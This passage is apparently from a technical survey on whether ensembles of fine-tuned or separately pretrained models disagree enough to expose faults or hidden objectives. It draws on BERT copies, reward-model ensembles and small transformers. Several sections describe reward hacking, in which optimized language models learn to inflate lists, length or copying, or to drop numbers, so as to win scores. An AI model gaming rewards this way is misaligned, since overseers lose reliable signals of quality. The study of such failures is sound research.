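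StarSSE beat the plain copies in five of the six rows, closing 39% to 81% of the gap to separately pretrained networks. The StarSSE figures are averages of only two runs, and the CIFAR-10 differences are too small to mean much.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tried to push members out of the basin with higher learning rates and longer cycles. In the chained method, this produced a barrier between the first and fifth networks, but the individual networks got worse and the ensemble lost accuracy as it grew. The best settings for both methods kept every member inside the basin. They suspect that training fails outside the basin because the updates account only for the new task and nothing preserves what the network learned in pretraining. They leave open whether a better method could succeed there. The result was much the same when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a branch for disagreeing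 with its parent.

StarSSE also lost its advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Its best ensembles did worse than plain fine-tuned copies on CIFAR-100 images with added noise, compression and other damage. This is a serious weakness in an ensemble meant to expose faults, since faults that show up on ordinary inputs are easy to find without one. On a larger model, CLIP, StarSSE again beat plain copies on ordinary photographs, but the team left out separately pretrained networks because of the cost.

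### A hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained parameters on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies chose the same label on 93.1% of the examples on average. If their errors were independent, two copies this accurate would agree on at most 73%. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes, though some of those examples are arguably mislabeled.

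McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear there. This works for "The baker and the pilot sang" and "The pilot sang", but not for "The baker thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the baker". On the pairs where this shortcut fails, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the subset that swaps subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

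The copies all did poorly on some HANS examples. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The baker was thanked by the pilot", and the second wrongly reversed the roles, as in "The baker thanked the pilot", no copy scored above 4%. An ensemble of all 100 would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* connected these differences to loss basins. It took the five copies that scored best on the same-words pairs and the five that scored worst, and interpolated between the parameters of each pair of copies. The loss on ordinary MNLI sentences barely rose between two good copies or between two bad ones. There was a loss barrier between a good copy and a bad one, although both did well on those sentences.

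The paper sorts all the copies with a stricter test, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks. Suppose both ends have a loss of 0.50, and the loss along the line dips to 0.40, rises to 0.48 and dips to 0.40 again. There is no barrier relative to the ends, but there is one of 0.08 between the two dips. Grouping the copies by this gap gave two clusters, or basins. Copies in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Copies in the larger one took grammar into account but were more prone to another shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a true sentence as true.

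On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the copies also formed distinct clusters. On a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only a very few copies fell outside the main group. Longer fine-tuning did not bring the clusters together. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its center. Realigning the neurons didn't remove the barriers either, although a better matching of neurons may exist.

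The convexity gap could be useful for auditing because it can be computed from only the parameters and ordinary test data. A builder could find out that a set of copies has split into two strategies without knowing which inputs would reveal the difference. The gap cannot show which strategy is right.

### How the copies can be both alike and different

These results fit together if the fine-tuning data determine the answer for most inputs but not all. A network can label most MNLI training sentences correctly either by using grammar or by counting shared words. The two strategies therefore have similar training loss, and small random differences in data order can determine which one a copy learns. All the copies then agree on sentences like those in the training set, but disagree on sentences where the two strategies give different answers.

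*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* offers two possible reasons why text classifiers split into separate basins while image classifiers did not. Image classifiers may rely mostly on local textures and shapes, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence. Early training on the image tasks may also be close to linear, so that runs settle into the same basin before they can diverge.

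If 10% of fine-tuning runs end in a second basin, the chance that five copies all land in the main one is $0.9^5$, or 59%. An experiment or ensemble with only a few copies can therefore easily miss a minority strategy.

The pretrained checkpoint also affects how much the copies vary. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's variation came from which test examples a run happened to get right. Without that source of variation, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Copies of the smaller model were therefore about equally good at the task, while copies of the larger one differed in ability.

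### Several output heads on a frozen network

Copying only the last part of the network can take even less compute. In the version that takes the least, one pretrained network stays frozen and turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. Several small output layers, called heads, learn separately to turn those features into answers.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains why heads trained on the same features often disagree little. They also share the same labels and loss, so they tend to learn nearly the same function even when their parameters differ. The paper calls this diversity collapse. For heads with a single linear layer, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the head's parameters, and adding a small penalty on large parameters gives it exactly one minimum. Every such head that trains for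 long enough reaches that minimum, whatever its seed.

Heads also cannot recover information that the frozen part of the network discards. If two inputs produce the same features, each head gives both the same output. So if a fault in the frozen part gave a dangerous input the same features as harmless ones, none of the heads could tell them apart.

One remedy is to train the heads to disagree on unusual inputs while agreeing on ordinary ones, as the spiking-network paper does. Another is to share less of the network. *NeuroTrails* (2025) trains networks that share their early layers and then split, with the length of the shared part as a tunable setting. Heads that split off too late often fail to separate enough, and the best results came at an intermediate level of disagreement. Different starting values may not be enough to keep members apart either. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based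 Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives members different starting values on a shared network but does nothing to maintain the differences, so their spread can drift during training.

Nam and Lee make ensemble members without any further training, by storing one model's parameters at low precision and rounding each one up or down at random. A parameter 30% of the way from one permitted value to the next rounds up 30% of the time. With ten such members at four bits per parameter, the error of an image model with 307 million parameters fell from 16.5% to 16.0%, but the members hardly disagreed. With a model of 6 million parameters, the members disagreed about thirteen times as much by their measure, and error rose from 24.3% to 29.8%. Random rounding is useful for steadying predictions, but there is no obvious reason it would leave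 a learned objective in one member and remove it from another.

### Fine-tuned language models since 2025

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that random changes to a model's parameters barely affect performance until they pass a certain size, and that larger language models tolerate larger changes. They describe pretraining as forming a broad basin for basic abilities, and fine-tuning as forming narrower ones for skills such as coding or for safe behavior. But performance falls quickly in the worst directions, and fine-tuning meant to do damage moves the parameters nearly along those directions. They argue that harmless fine-tuning that stays in the basin should preserve earlier abilities. If the same holds for unwanted behavior learned in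 pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning would also leave it in place.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barrier between language models fine-tuned with LoRA for different tasks. The barrier rose with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length. The paper suggests that LoRA's thin matrices keep the models in the pretrained basin. That is plausible, but the barrier was well above zero, so the models are better described as partway up the side of the basin than at its bottom.

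Behavior can vary by seed too, usually around a common tendency. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on each data set and scored how harmful the answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. But in every case fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the checkpoint they started from. Comparing the five copies with each other would have shown a moderate difference in harmfulness but missed the larger increase they all shared, which a comparison with the original checkpoint would have caught.

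### Training on rewards

Training on rewards might drive copies farther apart, since each copy learns from its own answers and early differences could grow. The available measurements mostly show how far a model moves from its base. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a language model of 32 billion parameters with versions of it that other researchers had trained on rewards for correct answers. The reward-trained versions solved problems from a mathematics competition, and at each token the team compared the probabilities that the trained model and the base gave to the possible next tokens. These were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method, DAPO, and at more than 98% with a more constrained method, SimpleRL. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the predictions at many more positions.

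These figures put a rough limit on how much two reward-trained copies can differ. If each is close to the base at 83% of positions in the same text, then both are close to the base, and so to each other, at no fewer than 66% of positions, even if their changes never overlap. With 98% each, the figure is at least 96%. This is only an illustration, because the measurements used each model's own responses rather than a shared text.

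Small differences can still matter a great deal, because one changed token can redirect everything after it. A 2% difference in a 3,000-token response is 60 tokens, each of which could change the text that follows. When the Qwen team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, accuracy rose progressively toward the trained model's level. Replacing a similar number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's brought its accuracy back down. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also finds that the two models differ most at the opening of a response, and that the difference drops sharply once both continue from the same words. Anyone comparing copies of a reasoning model would therefore learn more from the first few tokens and the final answers than from an average over the whole text.

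Internal signals have moved even less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary run with SimpleRL versions of several language models. On prompts that test when a model refuses, their internal signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base, where 1 means the same direction. Models trained to imitate another model's answers scored between 0.79 and 0.96. The paper warns that checkpoints that have barely changed are not evidence about reward training in general. The two SimpleRL results thus suggest that the method is conservative, and the wider changes under DAPO suggest that how far a model moves depends on how tightly the training method restrains its updates.

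*POETS* (2026) tests more directly whether long reward training separates members. It attaches several sets of LoRA matrices to one shared language model and trains them all on rewards. With a suitable learning rate for the LoRA matrices, the members' disagreement reached nearly its maximum after 5% of training, then slowly declined as they converged on the same way of earning reward. This pattern was intentional, because the method uses the early disagreement to explore different answers. For an ensemble meant to catch a bad habit that the reward encourages, the convergence would be a drawback, and the best time to compare members would be early in the run.

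That result concerns members trained against the same rewards. Rewards often come from another fine-tuned network, called a reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ten reward models with the same settings and training data gave widely different scores to the same answer. Copies trained against different reward models could therefore diverge more than copies that share one.

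## Pretraining seed against fine-tuning seed in reward models and small transformers

Most experiments on fine-tuned copies start from a single checkpoint, so they cannot show how much more the members would differ if each had its own pretraining run. To measure that, researchers pretrain a model with several seeds, fine-tune each result with several seeds, and compare members that share a pretraining run with members that do not. One group did this with reward models, and another with 278 small transformers that learned a made-up geography.

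### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. It usually starts as a pretrained language model and learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the one that people preferred. The usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

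$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 101.5 and 100.5. Two equally good reward models can therefore give scores at very different levels, which would make the lowest or median score of an ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues solve this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty proportional to the square of the two scores' sum, which centers each pair near zero.

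Developers use the scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the scores become the rewards that train the language model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should help if the others do not overrate the same answers as any one of them.

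### An ensemble that did not know where it was wrong

An early attempt to use such an ensemble failed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by asking people to label only the comparisons on which the ensemble's members disagreed. Each member was a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher, with a new random output layer. Each trained on a random half of the labeled comparisons.

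The task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these labels were no more accurate than models trained on labels for randomly chosen comparisons. A second method did no better. Each time, it picked a member at random and chose the comparison containing the summary that member scored highest.

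Gleave and Irving then tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members predicted the ensemble's error. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. This let them measure an ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

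They suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members close to each other. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. But they had no separately pretrained ensemble to compare with, and they acknowledged another possible reason for the first result, that random selection may be hard to beat on a task this narrow.

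### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran the missing comparison between pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, on the web corpus C4 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their seed, which determined the starting parameters and which texts a run received, since no run got through the whole corpus once. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

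In the three tasks, the reward model judged summaries of Reddit posts, judged replies from a helpful assistant, and scored how factually faithful news summaries were to their articles. For the third task, it based its scores on what it had learned from labeled examples of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on test data like their training data. At the largest size, they agreed with the human preference on an average of 71.4% of summary pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean and standard deviation were 69.2% and 0.6 points on assistant replies, and 91.3% and 0.5 points on the factual task.

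Differences appeared when the reward models had to choose among many new answers. Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 candidates 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they came from different runs. Random picks would coincide 1.6% of the time.

The scores show the same effect. A reward model of the largest size gave the summary it had picked from 64 candidates an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave that summary 2.63, and models from different runs gave it 2.35, while the average for an unselected summary was 0.67. Compared with the models from different runs, the first model overrated its choice by 0.53. Comparison with models from the same run revealed only 0.25 of that, or 47%. At the smallest size, it revealed 27%. On assistant replies, with 32 candidates, the share rose from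 36% at the smallest size to 59% at the largest.

These percentages roughly correspond to the retained share, though they measure scores for selected answers instead of predictions on ordinary text. Like the latest branches in the byte-level experiment, the fine-tuned copies disagreed relatively more as the models grew, but with only three sizes it is hard to say whether that would continue. The unrelated models also give a lower bound on the true overrating, because comparing them with the first model misses any error they share with it.

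During reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores, the other reward models' rankings of the language model's outputs agreed less and less, especially when the penalty for moving away from the language model's original behavior was small. Agreement was lower throughout training between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run.

### What the two kinds of ensemble gained

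Eisenstein and colleagues then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of one kind came from five different pretraining runs, while the members of the other shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed. Each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries or of 32 assistant replies, and a larger T5 reward model compared that choice with an unselected answer from the same language model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the ensemble's choice won when the ensemble averaged its members' scores.

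| Task | Parameters | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

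In every row, ensembles from separate pretraining runs did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave about 40% of the improvement from varying the pretraining seed on summaries, and between 52% and 70% on assistant replies. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or subtracting the standard deviation, usually did no better than the plain average.

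The larger T5 model had trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, to compare the answers chosen by the largest reward models. Ensembles again beat single models on both tasks. Ensembles of separately pretrained models were clearly better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed on summaries, but the difference on assistant replies was not statistically significant.

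With reinforcement learning, separate pretraining helped most when the reward models were small and the language model was penalized little for moving away from its starting point. With the smallest reward models on assistant replies, halving the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score from the larger T5 model, though it should have let the language model find better answers. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.37 and 2.36 on summaries under the smallest penalty, well ahead of the single model's 1.73.

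### Mistakes that survived separate pretraining

Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models from separate pretraining runs to look for ways the outputs had drifted far from both the original language model and the preference data.

On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half the outputs were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels do not obviously explain the increase.

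On the summary task, optimizing against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest passage they copied from the original post. Here people did slightly prefer longer summaries and ones that copied more, but the optimized summaries went far beyond anything in the preference data.

On the factual task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. Every ensemble member rewarded this, and the two kinds of ensemble performed about the same, only slightly better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues think the task gave every reward model the same simple route to a high score.

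Their general explanation is that ensembles disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data support more than one interpretation, but can agree far from the data. Suppose every member has learned from the same comparisons that a slightly longer summary is slightly better. Each may extend this rule and give a high score to a summary twice as long, although none saw such a summary in training. The scores would then agree without showing that the members were extrapolating.

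All members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these caused their shared mistakes. An ensemble meant to expose a hidden objective could fail in the same way if the fine-tuning data reward that objective in every member.

### Two hundred and seventy-eight runs of one small model

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, could repeat pretraining far more often because their models were tiny. They trained a six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the starting parameters and the order of the data. The training text gives geometric facts about 5,175 code-named cities, such as `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`, but never their coordinates, so each network has to work out its own map from these facts.

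They then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%. Models pretrained on text that never related the two groups reached at most 20%, so Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing only if it scored above 20.5%.

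The 278 models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 passed the threshold, and 15 reached 30%. The checks a builder would normally run did little to predict which models would do well on mixed groups. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, two were among the best 15, about as many as a random pick would give. On new questions about cities from a single group, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed on mixed groups could do as well as those that succeeded.

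To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, with a different seed each time. The table shows how accuracy on mixed groups varied among the fourteen copies of each model.

| Pretrained model | Lowest (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Good | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
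| Borderline | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Borderline | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Borderline | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
| Poor | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Poor | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in this grid, which is too high for a typical case because Yang and Park had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range. When they repeated the test with 43 randomly drawn pretrained models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. On this task, then, changing only the fine-tuning seed would produce about a quarter of the variance that comes from changing both seeds.

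The borderline models help reconcile this with the hundred copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned, whose accuracy on one kind of trick sentence ranged from 5% to 55%. Copies of a single checkpoint can vary widely if pretraining has left the network close to two different solutions. If pretraining has already determined which solution the copies will reach, nearly all of them will succeed or nearly all will fail, and an auditor with only those copies cannot tell that other pretraining runs would have turned out differently.

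Of the 278 models, 62 generalized, so an ensemble of five drawn at random would include at least one of them about 72% of the time, and its answers on mixed groups would differ from those of the models that failed. Five fine-tuned copies of one poor model would almost never include a model that generalized.

### When the outcome is settled

The difference between good and poor runs appeared well before the end of pretraining. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached a particular loss. The runs took 230,000 to 656,000 steps to reach that loss, or 35% to 100% of their training. Accuracy on mixed groups still ranged from 8% to 45%, and a run's result at this checkpoint correlated at 0.84 with its result at the end of pretraining. Branches made after that point would therefore probably have shared their parent's success or failure, although Yang and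 Park did not train any.

They also tested whether the starting parameters or the data order made a run good. They took ten runs and trained a new model for every pairing of one run's starting parameters with another's data order, ninety in all. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting parameters would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other starting parameters (0.02). Fourteen of the ninety new models passed the threshold. A good result came from the combination, so a builder who keeps the starting parameters and reorders the data from the first step can still get a very different model. This fits the earlier experiments on the unstable start of training, but each combination was trained only once.

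### Moving one run's internal map into another

Yang and Park traced the differences to each network's representation, the pattern of internal signals it produces for each city. In one test, they gave the network the correct coordinates as an extra internal signal during both stages of training, and average accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17% to 90%. When they assigned the same coordinates to the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 17%.

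They also copied the representation of a good run, the teacher, into a poor run, the recipient:

1. Continue the recipient's pretraining on ordinary text for a while, with an added penalty on the squared difference between its fifth-layer signals and the teacher's.
2. Fine-tune the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

Two poor runs went from 10% and 8% under plain fine-tuning to 28% and 27% when trained to match a teacher's internal signals. Yang and Park also trained the same recipients to match the teacher's predictions on the same text instead. This raised the share of positions where the recipient and the teacher had the same most likely next character from 81% to 83% or 84%, but accuracy on mixed groups stayed at 7%. They then used 274 runs in turn as teachers for one poor run. The recipient tended to gain more from teachers that did better when a penalty kept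 their own representations from changing much during fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.70.

Two models can thus give nearly the same predictions on ordinary text, and so have a low spread, but still learn different things from the same fine-tuning. The retained share of a branched ensemble depends only on predictions, so it cannot be used to detect this difference before the fine-tuning.

The penalty on changes to a model's own representation also made it easier to tell which models would generalize. Under plain fine-tuning, a poor model could fit the training examples by changing its representation, and it still scored well on similar questions. With the penalty, accuracy on those questions ranged from 10% to 86% and rose and fell with accuracy on mixed groups. Yang and Park found that a 70% cutoff on these questions separated the models that generalized from those that did not, with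 few mistakes. If the test works beyond this task, a builder could use it without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to try.

### The check on Pythia models

To see whether any of this holds for models trained on real text, Yang and Park used Pythia, whose developers have released ten runs at 160 million parameters and ten at 410 million. Runs of the same size differ only in their seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city belongs to. They then asked the models for the country of 160 people whose training text had never put the two facts together, a test on which guessing would get 5% right.

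Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the ten larger ones. Copying a strong run's representation into the weakest of the smaller models raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%, compared with about 26% when the model was tied to its own original representation. Copying similarly helped two weak models at the larger size, but only when it used layers near the output and a light penalty. An earlier attempt with middle layers and a heavier penalty did no better than tying the model to its own representation.

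The Pythia check supports the claim about representations more than the claim about seeds. Yang and Park compared the ten pretraining runs using a single fine-tuning seed and did not divide the variance between the two, so part of the range could come from the fine-tuning seed. The range is smaller than the 7% to 50% on the synthetic task, which may mean that chance has less effect when models are pretrained on varied text.

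The synthetic task is also an unusually hard test of fine-tuning. It tests whether a network has placed two groups of cities on one map, and 78% of the runs failed. A real model learns many things, and some of them may come out the same in every run. Yang and Park found no simple measure of a pretrained representation that reliably identifies the good runs, so they cannot say which feature of the representation matters. They also studied whether a model acquires an ability, not whether it acquires a hidden objective, though that would plausibly depend on the pretraining seed too.

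### Reward-model ensembles since 2023

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that reward-model ensembles need, rather than making their members more independent. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including many small output heads on one shared network, LoRA ensembles, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. LoRA ensembles have resisted reward hacking better than separate heads. Eisenstein and colleagues, who had found the least diversity in ensembles that share a pretrained model, pointed out that the LoRA and parameter-averaging methods they knew of all started from one.

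Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten fine-tuned reward models disagreed so widely, propose restraining the language model more on the answers where the reward models disagree. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is its original probability multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R}{\beta\sigma^2}\right),$$

up to a constant, where $\hat R$ is the average score, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the members, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the restraint. In a small simulation with three possible answers, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting point from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation assumes that errors are random, with a known variance. If all ten members overrate a bad answer by the same amount, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero, and the formula favors that answer more strongly than one on which the members disagree.

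Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out this weakness mathematically. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error $c + u_j$ on an answer, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is its own, with all the parts independent. Then the variance of the averaged score's error and the expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

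The second formula does not include the common error. Five reward models whose own errors have a variance of 0.5 have a disagreement of 0.4, whatever their common error. The error variance of their averaged score is 0.1 if they have no common error, but 0.6 if the common error also has a variance of 0.5.

The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share, because adding some amount $h$ to the true quality of an answer and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores the same. Finding a common error therefore takes something outside the ensemble, such as human judgment or an exact check of the answer. Searching more candidates can also make the error worse. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the upper limit on how much a search overrates its choice grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates, so going from 4 candidates to 64 raises the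 limit by 73%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how fast averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking. The result depends on how close the averaged score comes to the true reward. An error shared by all the models would limit how close it can get, however many are averaged.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models counted as about 1.5 independent ones. They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Together, the five chose a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, about three percentage points more than the average for single reward models, and no more elaborate weighting of the scores clearly beat the plain average. The improvement is small, but the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

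Newer evidence also suggests that pretraining has a lasting effect on reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores that reward models gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words about personal achievement and independence, such as "Freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "Love". The same difference appeared in the pretrained models before any preference training.

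One group trained reward models on a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings to see whether preference data would remove the gap between them. The gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. It largely closed with about 100,000 comparisons or more, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. In reward models from another group, whose training method deliberately preserves more of the original model, the gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seed, so these figures don't measure the effect of a new seed alone. They show that reward models can still differ according to their pretraining even when they learn from exactly the same preferences.

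Separate origins do not fully prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems using the judgments of four models, each from a different developer. The reward was the average log-probability the four gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was less independent than its four developers suggest.

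## Changing the seed, the architecture, the training method and the data

Some reward hacks persisted even in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues built from separate pretraining runs, which differed only in their seed. A builder who is already doing another pretraining run can also change the architecture, the training method or the corpus, often with about the same compute. The most systematic measurement of what these changes add is from 2021 and covers image classifiers.

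### Eighty-two image models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 image models and compared them with one base model, a ResNet-50 that had learned from labeled ImageNet photographs. They sorted the comparisons into five categories, in order of how far the second model's training departed from that of the base:

1. **Reinitialization:** only the seed differs.
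2. **Hyperparameters:** the architecture is the same, but settings such as the learning rate differ.
3. **Architecture:** a different design learns from the same labeled photographs.
4. **Framework:** the model has a different training objective on the same photographs. SimCLR, for example, learns to match two altered versions of one photograph.
5. **Dataset:** the model learns from a much larger collection. CLIP and ALIGN, for example, learn to match images with the text that accompanies them.

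The categories overlap, since a new architecture usually needs new training settings, and a model trained on a new dataset often has a new objective and design too.

For the main analysis, they kept only models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that higher accuracy would not be mistaken for greater difference between models. They measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models gets right. They also pooled each model's outputs with those of the base model. The table averages their individual results by category.

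| What differs from the base model | Models | Images only one model gets right (%) | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 9.5 | 77.1 |
| Architecture | 17 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| Framework | 2 | 12.6 | 78.1 |
| Dataset | 4 | 18.4 | 81.7 |

Changing the hyperparameters produced slightly more disagreement than changing the seed, but no better ensembles, because many of the new settings made the second model worse. Changing the architecture increased disagreement and produced better ensembles. The framework row includes only two models, one of which also has a different architecture, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the objective alone.

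Of the four models in the dataset row, one was trained on a larger, labeled version of ImageNet. Its inconsistency with the base model was 12.5%, no higher than that of some models with new architectures. The other three were trained on images paired with text, and their inconsistency ranged from 16.9% to 23.0%. More data of the same kind may therefore add little inconsistency. But the three image-text models also had a different training objective, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

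### How often the image models failed together

An auditor cares most about the images that both models get wrong. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the images, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + d}{2}.$$

The base model was right on 76.5% of images and the copy with a new seed on 76.2%. Their inconsistency was 8.5%, so both were wrong on 19.4% of images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.6%, so joint failures were about 3.5 times the chance rate. ALIGN, the most different model, had an accuracy of 75.5% and an inconsistency of 23.0% with the base model. Both were wrong on 12.5% of images, about 2.2 times the chance rate.

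When the base model was wrong, the copy with a new seed was also wrong more than 80% of the time, and ALIGN was also wrong 53% of the time. Changing nearly everything about the training removed only about a third of the joint failures. Some of the rest probably come from photographs that are mislabeled or hard for any classifier, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

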